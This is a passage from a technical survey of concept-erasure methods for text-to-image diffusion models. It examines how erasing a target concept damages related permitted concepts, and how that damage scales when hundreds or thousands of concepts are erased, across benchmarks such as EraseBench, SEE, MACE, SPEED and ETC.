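Some prohibitions damage a model's permitted abilities far more than others, a difference that counting prohibitions misses. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* reports results for AdvUnlearn, an erasure method that trains a model against prompts chosen to bring the target back. In edits with one target each, erasing "castle" removed it from every test image and kept 83 percent of the model's accuracy on related buildings such as palaces and fortresses. Erasing "dog" left dogs in 4 percent of the images and kept only 63 percent of the accuracy on related concepts. The paper attributes the difference to overlap, the share of a target's internal representation that other concepts also use.

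### The overlap coefficient

Take one cross-attention layer at one denoising step and average its output over all positions in the picture. Each prompt p then gives one vector, Φ(p). The region R_u of a concept u consists of the vectors of all prompts whose images show u, padded by a small distance ρ so that the region has a volume. The overlap coefficient of u is

κ = vol(R_u ∩ ⋃ R_c) / vol(R_u),

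where the union runs over all other concepts c. If κ is 0, the target has its region to itself. If κ is 1, other concepts share all of it.

Volumes are impractical to compute in so many dimensions, so *You Can't Have It Both Ways* estimates κ from samples. It fills each of 50 prompt templates with the target, ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated controls in turn. A candidate counts as a neighbour if its average vector is close enough to the target's. The estimate is the share of the target's 50 vectors that lie within ρ of any neighbour's vector, where ρ is the median distance between pairs of the target's vectors.

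In Stable Diffusion 1.4 this gives 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. Horse has seven neighbours and castle has six, so the number of neighbours doesn't explain the gap between them. "Mare" alone covers 78 percent of horse's vectors, while no neighbour of castle covers more than 12 percent.

The ranking is more reliable than the values. Castle's estimate rises to 0.77 when measured at denoising step 10 instead of 25, and it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers. Castle still has the lowest estimate at every step tested and in five of the six layers.

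The choice of neighbours is a bigger worry. The neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. Someone who prohibits dogs presumably wants labradors prohibited too, so a model that stops drawing them may be applying the prohibition correctly rather than too broadly. A high κ may therefore partly reflect that the "neighbours" are examples of the target. This is less of a problem for "castle", because most of its neighbours, such as palace and cathedral, are different kinds of building.

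### The bound and its proof

Let ε be the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Let γ be a limit on how far the edit moves Φ(p), on average, for prompts about other concepts. The theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where L limits how fast the chance of drawing a concept can change as Φ moves. In words, an edit must disturb other concepts more if it removes the target more thoroughly or if they share more of the target's region. Whenever κ is above zero, perfect erasure with no disturbance is impossible. With the paper's estimate of L, 0.174, and ε at 0.05, the minimum average movement is 4.4 units for horse and 1.5 for castle.

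The proof begins with a prompt that used to produce a horse and must now do so with probability at most ε. If moving the prompt's vector by one unit changes that probability by at most L, the vector has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. But other concepts share a fraction κ of horse's region, so the edit moves their vectors too.

This argument assumes that generation is smooth, meaning that some finite L exists. To test this, the researchers swapped a synonym, a new scene, a related concept or an unrelated concept into prompts. Across hundreds of pairs, the chance of drawing the original concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the constant seems to have been chosen to fit these same pairs, in which case they could not have violated it. All the pairs also came from the unedited model, whereas the proof compares one prompt before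 and after an edit. An edit can alter other parts of the network and so change the generated image without moving Φ much.

The other stated assumption, minimum displacement, is that a successful erasure must move every vector in the target's region by at least some distance Δ. Smoothness already implies this, so the two assumptions are largely dependent on each other. The evidence comes from six methods that erased "horse", all of which moved the horse vectors by averages of roughly 6 to 16 units, against a predicted minimum of 5.5. With TRUST, which retrains only the neurons most associated with the target, horse prompts moved by 15.8 units, related animals by 8.8 and unrelated concepts by 3.1. This fits the idea that movement spreads through shared regions. However, averages can't show that every vector moved far enough.

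SEOT casts doubt on both assumptions. It modifies the prompt's embedding during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. It kept the target out of 82.6 percent of images whose prompts named it, yet it caused no measurable movement at the layer used to compare displacement across targets. If the image changes and Φ does not, no finite L exists at that layer, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply there.

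The proof also needs a third assumption, stated only in the appendix, that at least a share κ of all prompts about other concepts falls in the overlap. This is hard to believe because γ averages over every other concept equally, including unrelated ones such as teapots. The main experiments use 65 concepts. If horse overlaps only with its seven neighbours, at most 7 in 64 of the other prompts, about 11 percent, can fall in its region, far short of 81 percent.

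The padding creates a further gap, because a donkey prompt can land in the padding around horse's region without ever producing a horse, and an edit then need not move it. The bound is more plausible as a rule of thumb about close neighbours than as a theorem about everything else the model can draw.

### Thirteen methods, one trade-off

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* tests the rule of thumb by comparing thirteen methods on the five targets, one at a time, with about 200 images for most kinds of prompt. Some prompts name the target. Others leave it out but include words that often accompany it in captions, such as "moat" and "drawbridge" for a castle. If the target still appears in the image, that counts as leakage. The remaining prompts name neighbours or unrelated controls, and their scores are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

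| Method | Target absent when named | Target appears when hinted at | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

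STEREO searches for embeddings that bring the target back, then suppresses the subspace they span. It nearly ends leakage but keeps only 18 percent of the neighbours. SEOT keeps 85 percent but leaks on about a quarter of the hints. None of the thirteen methods removes, on average, more than 90 percent of named targets while keeping more than 80 percent of neighbours.

Reducing leakage trades off against limiting damage to neighbouring content. A narrow edit leaves part of the target's region untouched, so a hint can still elicit the target, while an edit broad enough to cover the whole region also changes whatever else lies there.

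Overlap can't explain all of STEREO's damage, though. SLD, which steers generation away from the target without changing any weights, leaks less than STEREO and keeps more than three times as many neighbours. RECE, an extension of UCE, does about as well as SLD. STEREO was designed to resist deliberate attacks, which these hints do not test, so the extra damage may bring a benefit that the table does not show. Concept Pinpoint Eraser, the gated method described earlier, removed 99.6 percent of named targets and kept 71.9 percent of neighbours, which is still a large loss but the best result among the four methods that removed at least 99 percent.

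With STEREO, the damage grows with κ. The share of neighbours kept falls from 32 percent for castle to 28 for cat, 15 for horse, 14 for bear and 2 for dog. The average movement of neighbours' vectors rises almost in proportion to κ, from 75.9 units for castle to 257.0 for dog. With ESD, a standard fine-tuning method, the vectors also move more as κ rises, but the pictures show more of dog's neighbours kept (94 percent) than castle's (83 percent). ESD also erased dogs less thoroughly, which probably explains some of the reversal.

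Four of the five targets have similar values of κ, so much of the trend depends on castle. Five more targets fill the gap, with κ ranging from 0.37 for snake to 0.83 for car. Averaged over four methods, the share of neighbours kept falls steadily as κ rises, but only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent. The methods erased cars less thoroughly than snakes, which may hide part of the effect. Nearly all the neighbours in this batch are examples of their targets (cobras for snake, sedans for car), so differences in the share of such neighbours can't easily explain the trend here.

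Tests on two newer image generators gave mixed support. The researchers used ESD to erase three concepts from SDXL. The model kept 90.9 percent of neighbours for cat (κ = 0.65), 85.0 percent for castle (κ = 0.72) and 77.1 percent for dog (κ = 0.92), even though dog was the least thoroughly erased. Castle's κ was 0.27 in the older model, so overlap depends on the model as well as the concept.

FLUX has no equivalent layer, and a substitute estimate of κ was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so it is still unknown whether damage in FLUX follows κ. ESD severely damaged neighbouring concepts, keeping only 36 to 41 percent of them, but kept at least 95 percent of unrelated concepts. Results for castle were little better than for dog. FLUX's text encoder showed no measurable overlap for any of the five original targets, so the damage probably arises later in the network.

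### Similar, paired and related concepts

Three benchmarks measure damage to neighbours without estimating κ. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) present EraseBench, which covers over 100 concepts and four kinds of relation: similar appearance (cat and tiger), similar artistic style (Degas and Cassatt), shared category (goldfish and guppy) and familiar pairing (sun and moon). They erased one member of each group from Stable Diffusion and had CLIP classify pictures of the others, using more than ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. The table gives the percentage of permitted concepts drawn correctly.

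| Method | Look-alike objects | Similar artists | Same category | Familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.0 | 69.0 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 |

A lock looks nothing like a key, so the losses for pairs may mean that appearing together in captions is enough to link two concepts. UCE did much better on look-alike objects, at 82.7 percent, but still drew the forbidden object in 41.8 percent of images that should not have contained it.

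Image quality also fell when edited models drew permitted concepts correctly. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images of permitted concepts, one from the original model and one from an edited model, and mostly judged the original model's images better in quality and less distorted.

Amara and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding neighbouring concepts to the retain set. When they erased "cat" and added tiger, panther and similar animals one by one, images of the permitted animals improved, but the model gradually started generating cats again. Adding unrelated concepts such as a house or a boat did not prevent the distortions. The evidence is example pictures, not rates, but it shows the trade-off within a single method, so differences between methods can't explain it.

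Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) test finer distinctions in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their benchmark, SEE, combines 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They generated four images per prompt with each of six erasure methods. Accuracy on permitted concepts fell from about 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent, and it fell more for concepts closer to the erased one. Erasing "cup" cut accuracy on "wine glass" from 91 percent to between 41 and 47 percent, depending on the method.

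Erasing broad categories had the opposite problem. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for cars, bicycles and other specific vehicles still produced vehicles over 90 percent of the time. For eight of the eleven categories tested, the rate was still roughly 80 percent or more with nearly all the methods. Saha and colleagues count these images as failures to erase, whereas the thirteen-method comparison counts it as a success if a model can still produce a labrador after "dog" is erased. EraseBench lists "puppy" and "beagle" as other names for a dog that should also be erased. Measuring damage to neighbouring concepts requires deciding where the prohibition ends, and that boundary differs between these benchmarks.

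SEE also shows that erasing a target object can make its attributes more likely to appear on a permitted object, which tests of single objects would miss. Given a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model with "couch" erased may draw a blue plant. In prompts of this form, the target's attribute appeared on the permitted object in 35 percent of the original model's images and in 52 to 61 percent after erasure.

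In EMMA, the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, MACE reduced accuracy much more on objects similar to the target than on random ones. ESD showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 87.8 percent on random objects and 74.6 percent on similar ones. This is the cleanest evidence that similarity matters, because both groups started with about equal accuracy and went through the same edits.

The pattern is weaker for celebrities and artistic styles than for objects. With MACE, accuracy was 89.9 percent on random permitted celebrities and 89.5 percent on similar ones. ESD reduced accuracy on artistic styles from 67.5 to 31.3 percent even for randomly chosen styles, and from 68.7 to 20.0 percent for similar ones. Perhaps styles overlap so much that even a randomly chosen style is similar to a forbidden one.

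Absolute scores are much higher in EMMA than in SEE, although both use the same 79 objects. MACE kept 91.6 percent accuracy on random objects in EMMA and about 55 percent on permitted prompts in SEE. SEE's prompts add colours, sizes and materials, and some of its targets are combinations such as "blue couch". These differences may explain the gap, so a benchmark that uses only plain nouns could miss much of the damage.

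EMMA also tests leakage with descriptions that avoid the target's name. MACE kept objects out of 98.6 percent of images when the prompt named them, but out of only 70.5 percent when the prompt was a long description. The original model failed to draw the object from 23.2 percent of these descriptions, so erasure helped considerably, though much less than the test by name suggests.

### From one target to many

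The theorem and nearly all of these measurements concern one target at a time. Applying them to a set of targets is inference.

The simplest approach is to treat the whole erase set as one large target, "anything on the list". The proof then works as before, with κ now the share of the combined region that permitted concepts also use. A longer list covers more of the space and can overlap with more permitted concepts, but κ is a proportion, so it doesn't have to rise with the length of the list. If a developer erases horse together with mare, pony, donkey and its other neighbours, these no longer count as permitted, so their overlap with horse no longer counts towards κ. A dense cluster may therefore be easier to erase whole than in part, if the developer can accept losing every concept in it, including ones like zebra.

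Overlap alone doesn't predict interference. Suppose the damage to "mule" is the share of mule prompts that land in forbidden regions, and that the regions for "horse" and "donkey" each cover 30 percent of those prompts. Erasing both spoils at most 60 percent, and less if they cover some of the same prompts. A union is never larger than the sum of its parts, so on this account interference is zero or negative. Overlap can explain why one prohibition does a lot of damage, but something else has to explain why a hundred would do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone.

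Several edits could together damage a permitted concept if the movements they cause add up. Suppose the model still draws a recognisable mule after the mule's vector moves 5 units, but not after 8. Two edits that each push the vector 4 units in the same direction would be harmless separately, but together they would ruin the mule. Pushes in opposite directions would cancel out. A permitted concept with forbidden ones on every side is especially exposed, because an edit that protects it has few directions left in which to move the targets (this is the rank argument on a small scale). Concepts that many targets share are also at risk, such as "person" when the targets are all celebrities. Chatbots may have a similar problem with harmless requests that resemble several forbidden subjects, but the estimates of κ all come from image generators.

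The little direct evidence on clusters of related targets suggests that the damage they cause overlaps. Amara and colleagues scored images of permitted look-alikes for distortion, with higher scores meaning less distortion. The average was 71.9 when they erased one concept, 71.4 when they added unrelated targets, and 78.3 when they instead added other names for the same target, such as "kitten" for "cat". Erasing the related names together did less harm than erasing the main target alone, which is negative interference if the result holds up. However, "cat" and "kitten" are nearly the same target, so the result is weak evidence about erasing both "cat" and "tiger".

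Cartoon characters are a better test of separate targets that look alike. Upman and colleagues compare their method, CARE, with an earlier one, AdaVD, using CLIP scores, where lower means more thorough removal. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE removed Snoopy more thoroughly than AdaVD (19.45 against 20.29) but Mickey less thoroughly (22.55 against 19.93). CARE's design favours preserving concepts that resemble a target, which may protect one target when similar ones are erased together. They didn't erase Mickey alone, so the cause could also be that CARE removes Mickey poorly regardless of what else is erased.

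Saha and colleagues tested an extreme case of clustering by erasing all 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch". The models still drew couches when the variants were erased all at once, but erasing them one by one worked considerably better. Overlap alone would not predict this difference, since both procedures cover the same region. However, the comparison measures only how well the target was erased, so the one-by-one edits may have worked better just because they damaged everything more.

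## Erasing many concepts from an image generator in one go

A simple way to look for interference is to erase more concepts at once, starting from the original model each time, and repeat the same tests on permitted content. Gandikota and colleagues did this early on with UCE, their closed-form edit of the cross-attention matrices. In their experiment with 1,000 artists, some erased and the rest preserved, they used the edited model to generate images from 30,000 captions in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Besides CLIP score and FID, they measured LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person. Here it compares images generated before and after the edit from the same prompt and starting noise.

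| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

The images change from the first erasure, long before their quality drops. Erasing the first hundred artists lowers the CLIP score by 1.2 points, and erasing the next four hundred lowers it by another 9.0, so the average loss per artist nearly doubles. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a "critical mass" of artists to produce good images.

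Another possible cause is that the number of preserved artists fell from 900 to 500 over the same interval. Lu and colleagues later used UCE to erase 100 artists while preserving only 100 others, and got an FID of 77.72 and a CLIP score of 19.17. These results are about as bad as those from the original experiment at 500 or more erasures. The artists were different, but the comparison suggests that UCE's limit depends on how many artists it preserves as well as how many it erases.

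Two rival fine-tuning methods, Concept Ablation and SDD, failed differently, erasing each artist less thoroughly as the list grew. Too little training per artist may explain this. Concept Ablation's designers recommend 100 training steps per concept, but Gandikota and colleagues stopped at 1,000 steps in total because they found that the model deteriorated beyond that. With 100 artists, each got about ten steps. ESD-x, a version of the ESD method that trains only the cross-attention layers, also had 1,000 steps in total and still erased strongly, so limiting the total number of steps doesn't necessarily weaken the erasures.

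The same paper has a rare comparison of erasing targets alone and together. UCE erased ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and golf balls, each in its own copy of the model. A classifier then recognised the erased object in 2.6 percent of images on average, down from 78.2 percent. When all ten were erased from one model, the figure was 4.0 percent, so the erasures weakened one another by only 1.4 percentage points.

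### A thousand artists through the text encoder

In *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to exceed UCE's limit with EMCID, a method that edits the text encoder instead of the cross-attention layers. EMCID treats certain matrices in the encoder as lookup tables that take a key (the network's activity at the last word of a concept's name) and return a value.

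EMCID works in two stages. It first searches, separately for each target, for a small addition to the value that makes the rest of the model respond to, for example, "Van Gogh" as it would to "art". This takes up to 92 seconds per concept on one graphics card. It then solves a least-squares problem to build all the additions into the matrices, layer by layer, while changing the matrices' responses to a large collection of ordinary captions as little as possible. The protected material therefore doesn't shrink as the erase set grows, which removes the confusion in the UCE experiment.

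With fewer than 100 artists erased, EMCID preserved other artists only slightly better than UCE. At 500 and above, the gap was large, and UCE had ruined the model, whereas EMCID's COCO scores hardly changed even at 1,000. Erasing an artist's name may not erase all of that artist's works, however. Erasing "Vincent van Gogh" did not stop the model from drawing *The Starry Night*, which it had memorised, so Xiong and colleagues had to add the painting as a separate target.

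COCO scores can also miss substantial damage. In another test, Xiong and colleagues redirected 140 names for which Stable Diffusion generates the wrong thing, such as "snowbird", to more familiar names for the same things ("junco"). These edits are corrections rather than prohibitions, but they use the same operation as redirecting a target to an anchor. EMCID's CLIP score fell only from 26.62 to 26.24, and its FID rose from 13.93 to 15.00. Yet for pictures of unedited classes, a classifier's average confidence in the correct class, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.14 with EMCID and by 0.75 with UCE.

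### MACE and its hundred celebrities

Lu and colleagues built MACE for long lists of targets. It has three steps:

1. Because the text encoder mixes a target's meaning into the other words of the prompt, MACE first edits the key and value matrices with a least-squares formula like UCE's. In a prompt about an airplane, the surrounding words now produce the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had said "sky" instead. The word "airplane" itself keeps its old ones.
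2. The original model draws eight pictures of each target, and a segmentation program marks where the target appears in them. MACE then trains a LoRA for that target. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small addition to a large matrix, written as the product of two narrow matrices. Training lowers the attention that the marked patches pay to the target's name.
3. A last least-squares problem merges all the LoRAs into one matrix.

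For the merger, let W′ be the matrix after the first step and ΔWᵢ the LoRA for target i. MACE picks the W\* that minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖W\*·eᵢⱼ − (W′ + ΔWᵢ)·eᵢⱼ‖² + λ·Σₖ ‖W\*·pₖ − W·pₖ‖²,

where the eᵢⱼ are embeddings from prompts about target i, the pₖ are embeddings to preserve and W is the original matrix. The merged matrix should respond to each target's prompts as that target's own LoRA would. All the targets meet in this one linear matrix, so the capacity limits on linear edits apply here too.

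The second step trains mainly on the later denoising steps. Early in denoising, a portrait of Bill Clinton could still become any famous person named Bill, so a change at that point would also affect Bill Murray, whom the researchers wanted to keep. Lu and colleagues tested the parts of the method by erasing 100 celebrities and running a celebrity detector on pictures of those people and of 100 others. The table gives the percentage recognised.

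| Version | Erased celebrities | Permitted celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| First step only | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| LoRAs combined by a weighted average | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| LoRAs merged by least squares | 18.7 | 61.8 |
| Same, trained mainly on later denoising steps | 4.3 | 84.6 |

Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement from 32.2 to 61.8 percent to less interference among the LoRAs. Some of it may come from weaker erasure, though, since recognition of the erased celebrities rose from almost nothing to 18.7 percent. Changing the timing helped permitted celebrities almost as much and also improved erasure. Lu and colleagues report that the timing matters most when many targets share names with other people, so at least part of the damage at 100 targets came from shared names.

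MACE also removed forbidden artists' styles while largely preserving permitted ones. After it erased 100 artistic styles, the CLIP score fell from 29.63 to 22.59 for erased artists, but only from 28.90 to 28.58 for permitted artists. ESD-u, a version of ESD that edits the layers outside cross-attention, left both groups with similarly low scores, 19.66 for erased artists and 19.55 for permitted ones. But MACE's overall score still declined as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warned that this could limit attempts to erase thousands.

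### From ten celebrities to a hundred

Li and colleagues measured that decline when they compared SPEED, their null-space method, with older methods. Each cell shows the percentage of erased celebrities that the detector recognised, followed by the same percentage for 100 permitted celebrities.

| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.0 / 89.7 | 93.1 / 89.7 | 90.2 / 89.7 | – |
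| SPEED | 1.8 / 89.1 | 3.5 / 88.5 | 5.9 / 85.5 | 5 seconds |
| MACE | 1.6 / 87.7 | 3.4 / 84.3 | 4.8 / 80.2 | 29 minutes |
| UCE | 0.2 / 71.2 | 0.0 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 20.9 | 2 seconds |
| RECE | 0.3 / 67.4 | 1.0 / 19.8 | 2.4 / 23.7 | 11 seconds |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 / 77.9 | 64.0 / 75.4 | 42.9 / 58.8 | 2.5 hours |

If prohibitions interfere, each additional target should reduce recognition of permitted concepts by more than the last. With MACE, the loss per target instead falls, from about 0.19 points over the first ten targets to 0.09 over the next forty and 0.08 over the last fifty. This looks like ordinary accumulated collateral damage. SPEED's losses accelerate, from 0.015 points per target over the middle forty to 0.06 over the last fifty, but each underlying recognition score comes from only 500 pictures and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. UCE loses 18 points over the first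 ten targets and has too little recognition left at the end to show any acceleration.

SPEED and MACE also erase less completely as more targets are added. Recognition of erased celebrities roughly triples from 10 to 100 targets, although it stays low.

The kind of target can matter more than the number. When Li and colleagues erased only Snoopy, MACE changed the pictures of Pikachu about four times as much as SPEED did, with an FID of 65.71 against 16.81. This FID compares a model's own pictures before and after the edit, so it isn't comparable with the COCO scores above. When Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob were also erased, MACE's FID rose to 110.12. SPEED's FID was 22.51 with two characters erased and 21.40 with three.

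### Objects, faces and the word "person"

The damage seems to accelerate as more objects are erased. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* varies the number of erased objects and celebrities and tests 100 permitted concepts of each kind. It compares MACE with a new method, SuPLoRA. Each table cell gives accuracy on permitted celebrities, then on permitted objects.

| Erased | MACE | SuPLoRA |
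|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 83.9 / 92.9 | 84.6 / 93.4 |
| 20 objects | 81.0 / 79.9 | 83.3 / 82.5 |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.6 / 81.3 | 81.6 / 87.0 |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 76.6 / 59.1 | 82.0 / 73.9 |

The original model scored 86.8 percent on celebrities and 97.4 percent on objects, averaged over erased and permitted concepts. From that baseline, MACE loses 4.5 points of object accuracy with ten objects erased and 17.5 with twenty. Doubling the number of erased objects almost quadrupled the loss, which is roughly the pattern that clashes between pairs of them would produce.

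The loss more than doubled whatever the original model's exact accuracy was, because an exact doubling would require a starting accuracy of 105.9 percent. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap, but the choice of targets could explain it. The full erase set includes nine birds, and the permitted objects include the hummingbird, the toucan and the black stork. If most of the nine birds were in the second ten targets, those targets would do more damage for that reason alone. Repeating the test with the two sets of ten swapped would show whether the choice of targets explains the gap.

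Erasure in one domain also harmed another. With MACE, erasing 10 objects and no celebrities lowered accuracy on celebrities by about 3 points, and erasing 20 objects lowered it by about 6. Erasing 20 celebrities as well as the 20 objects caused the largest drop, from 79.9 to 59.1 percent accuracy on permitted objects. Faces and musical instruments look little alike, so visual overlap seems an unlikely cause. A more plausible cause is that MACE merges every LoRA into the same matrices, although no run erased the celebrities alone.

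Erasing celebrities also damages the model's images of "person", the category they all belong to. In the paper's example pictures, Stable Diffusion's images for that word get worse as more celebrities are erased, and after MACE was used to erase 30, the model no longer produced a coherent person. Each erasure suppresses features of one individual, and some of those features are common to everyone.

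SuPLoRA tries to protect the broader categories that the erased concepts belong to. It groups the targets by CLIP similarity, then uses a large language model to name the parent category that each group shares, such as "bird" for macaw and bald eagle. Each group gets one LoRA, which adds A·B·h to a layer's output for an embedding h. SuPLoRA fixes B in advance so that B·h is close to zero whenever h describes the parent, and trains only A. Training A to erase macaws therefore has almost no effect on "bird". SuPLoRA then merges the LoRAs much as MACE does.

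The paper's main test erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four sexual terms together. MACE kept 78.5 percent accuracy on permitted celebrities and 50.6 percent on permitted objects. SuPLoRA did better, keeping 83.4 percent and 65.0 percent, but still lost about a third of its accuracy on objects.

The grouping did little for permitted content. Removing it lowered average accuracy only from 72.9 to 72.5 percent, though it quadrupled storage. The fixed matrix B helped more, but much of its benefit came from restricting what training could change. In one comparison, an ordinary LoRA kept 56.5 percent of object accuracy. Fixing B at random values raised this to 59.9 percent, and choosing B to protect the parents raised it to 61.5 percent.

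FID was again a poor indicator of damage, at 18.36 for MACE and 17.92 for SuPLoRA despite a 14-point gap in object accuracy. For this test the researchers picked the 10,000 COCO captions least similar to any target, so the score covers the content that erasure was least likely to harm.

### Two thousand targets

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, using their method, ETC, to erase 2,072 concepts from one model: 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 characters.

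ETC starts from the fact that a name's embedding depends on the sentence around it. For each concept, the researchers put the name into 2,582 different sentences and recorded the embedding of its last token. They compressed each embedding to 32 numbers, z, and fitted a probability distribution to the results:

P(z) = Σᵢ πᵢ·t(z | μᵢ, Σᵢ, ν).

This is a mixture of four Student's t-distributions. Component i has weight πᵢ, centre μᵢ and a spread given by Σᵢ. Setting ν to 2 gives the distributions heavier tails than a bell curve, so they allow for more unusual uses of a name. In a smaller test with 50 celebrities, a mixture of bell curves left 9.0 percent of the erased people recognisable, compared with 0.2 percent for the t-distributions.

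Training samples from the dense middle of the distribution represent the target, and those from its sparse edge represent neighboring concepts that should stay unchanged. This means nobody has to list the concepts to preserve.

Each target also gets its own anchor, blended from three similar concepts. Chris Evans, for example, is mapped to a mixture of Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. After aligning the two sets of coordinates, ETC computes the simplest kind of map, z → Az + b, that brings the target's distribution as close as possible to the mixture. The result tends to fall between the three men and produces a face that matches none of them. Blended anchors also preserve permitted celebrities better than generic ones such as "a person". In the test with 50 targets, the detector recognised 89.4 percent of permitted celebrities with blended anchors and 86.5 percent with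 generic ones.

A module called MoEraser then learns all these maps at once. It is a mixture of experts, meaning a set of small networks with a router that chooses which of them process each token. For the 2,072 targets it has 16 experts, 12 of them active at a time, and 75 million parameters, about 7.6 percent of the original model. If M(f) is what the module adds to an embedding f, training minimises

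‖W·(f + M(f)) − W·g‖² + λ·‖W·(h + M(h)) − W·h‖²,

where f is a sample of the target, g is the point it should move to, h is a sample from the edge and W is the layer that receives the text embeddings. The module is nonlinear, so it can change f a great deal and leave a nearby h alone.

Anyone with the weights could delete such a module. To prevent this, Seo and colleagues add noise to W and train MoEraser to cancel it. Without the module, the model draws badly distorted pictures of everything. Preparing and training ETC took 7.4 hours on one graphics card, compared with 80.7 hours for MACE.

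### What people saw

No detector covers artists and cartoon characters well, so Seo and colleagues recruited 203 people to judge the pictures. Each participant saw 40 pairs, with one picture from the original model and one from an edited model. They said whether the edited model's picture still showed the concept and whether its quality had held up, but they didn't know if the concept was forbidden. The test included 1,034 permitted concepts.

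The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for celebrities, styles and characters, in that order. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the success rate on targets and the share of permitted concepts kept. SAFREE filters the prompt's embeddings during generation and needs no training. Concept Pinpoint Eraser is the earlier method with a separate gate for each target.

| Method | Target still there | Permitted concept kept | Quality of permitted pictures | Overall score |
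|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETC | 10 / 13 / 13 | 69 / 72 / 72 | 94 / 83 / 92 | 0.78 / 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 16 / 22 / 12 | 54 / 60 / 43 | 67 / 78 / 74 | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.58 |
| MACE | 40 / 31 / 16 | 47 / 32 / 16 | 70 / 67 / 64 | 0.53 / 0.43 / 0.27 |
| UCE | 20 / 25 / 21 | 28 / 24 / 14 | 29 / 52 / 37 | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.24 |
| SPEED | 22 / 14 / 10 | 22 / 19 / 13 | 60 / 73 / 63 | 0.34 / 0.32 / 0.22 |
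| SAFREE | 88 / 83 / 85 | 90 / 87 / 84 | 88 / 90 / 92 | 0.21 / 0.28 / 0.26 |

With SPEED, participants recognised 22 percent of forbidden celebrities and 22 percent of permitted ones. With MACE, they recognised 16 percent of both forbidden and permitted characters. Both methods had erased what they were supposed to keep about as much as what they were supposed to remove. ETC and Concept Pinpoint Eraser, which both use nonlinear modules, still left permitted concepts clearly more recognisable than forbidden ones. This is good evidence that linear edits reach their capacity somewhere between a hundred and two thousand targets, though Seo and colleagues had to choose new settings for UCE and MACE, neither of which was designed for this scale.

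ETC did some harm to permitted concepts. The study gives no results for the unedited model, but SAFREE is a close substitute because it removed so little. Participants recognised 90 percent of permitted celebrities with SAFREE and 69 percent with ETC, a difference of 21 points. The differences for styles and characters were 15 and 12 points. Each percentage is based on roughly 225 answers, so it is likely to be off by a few points but unlikely to be off by twenty.

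Seo and colleagues also showed the same images to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. It identified the right person in 96 percent of ETC's images of permitted celebrities, whereas by human judgement ETC preserved about two thirds of those celebrities. ETC ranked first in both evaluations. Human judgement seems the better guide to whether a face still looks like someone.

### Fifty targets, measured differently

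Seo and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 50 erased celebrities and 100 permitted ones, using the celebrity detector.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Permitted celebrities recognised | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.4 | 90.9 | 14.04 |
| ETC | 0.2 | 89.4 | 13.61 |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 0.4 | 88.3 | 14.13 |
| MACE | 3.3 | 84.6 | 12.40 |
| SPEED | 3.8 | 73.8 | 13.98 |
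| Forget-Me-Not | 60.0 | 56.0 | 12.53 |
| ESD-u | 21.2 | 28.2 | 15.98 |
| ESD-x | 7.3 | 10.4 | 14.40 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 1.4 | 97.09 |
| SAFREE | 86.7 | 90.2 | 14.01 |

With 50 targets, ETC leads MACE by under 5 points and Concept Pinpoint Eraser by about 1. With 2,072 targets, it leads them by 22 and 14 points on permitted celebrities. A test with 50 targets would therefore have given little idea of which methods could handle a long list.

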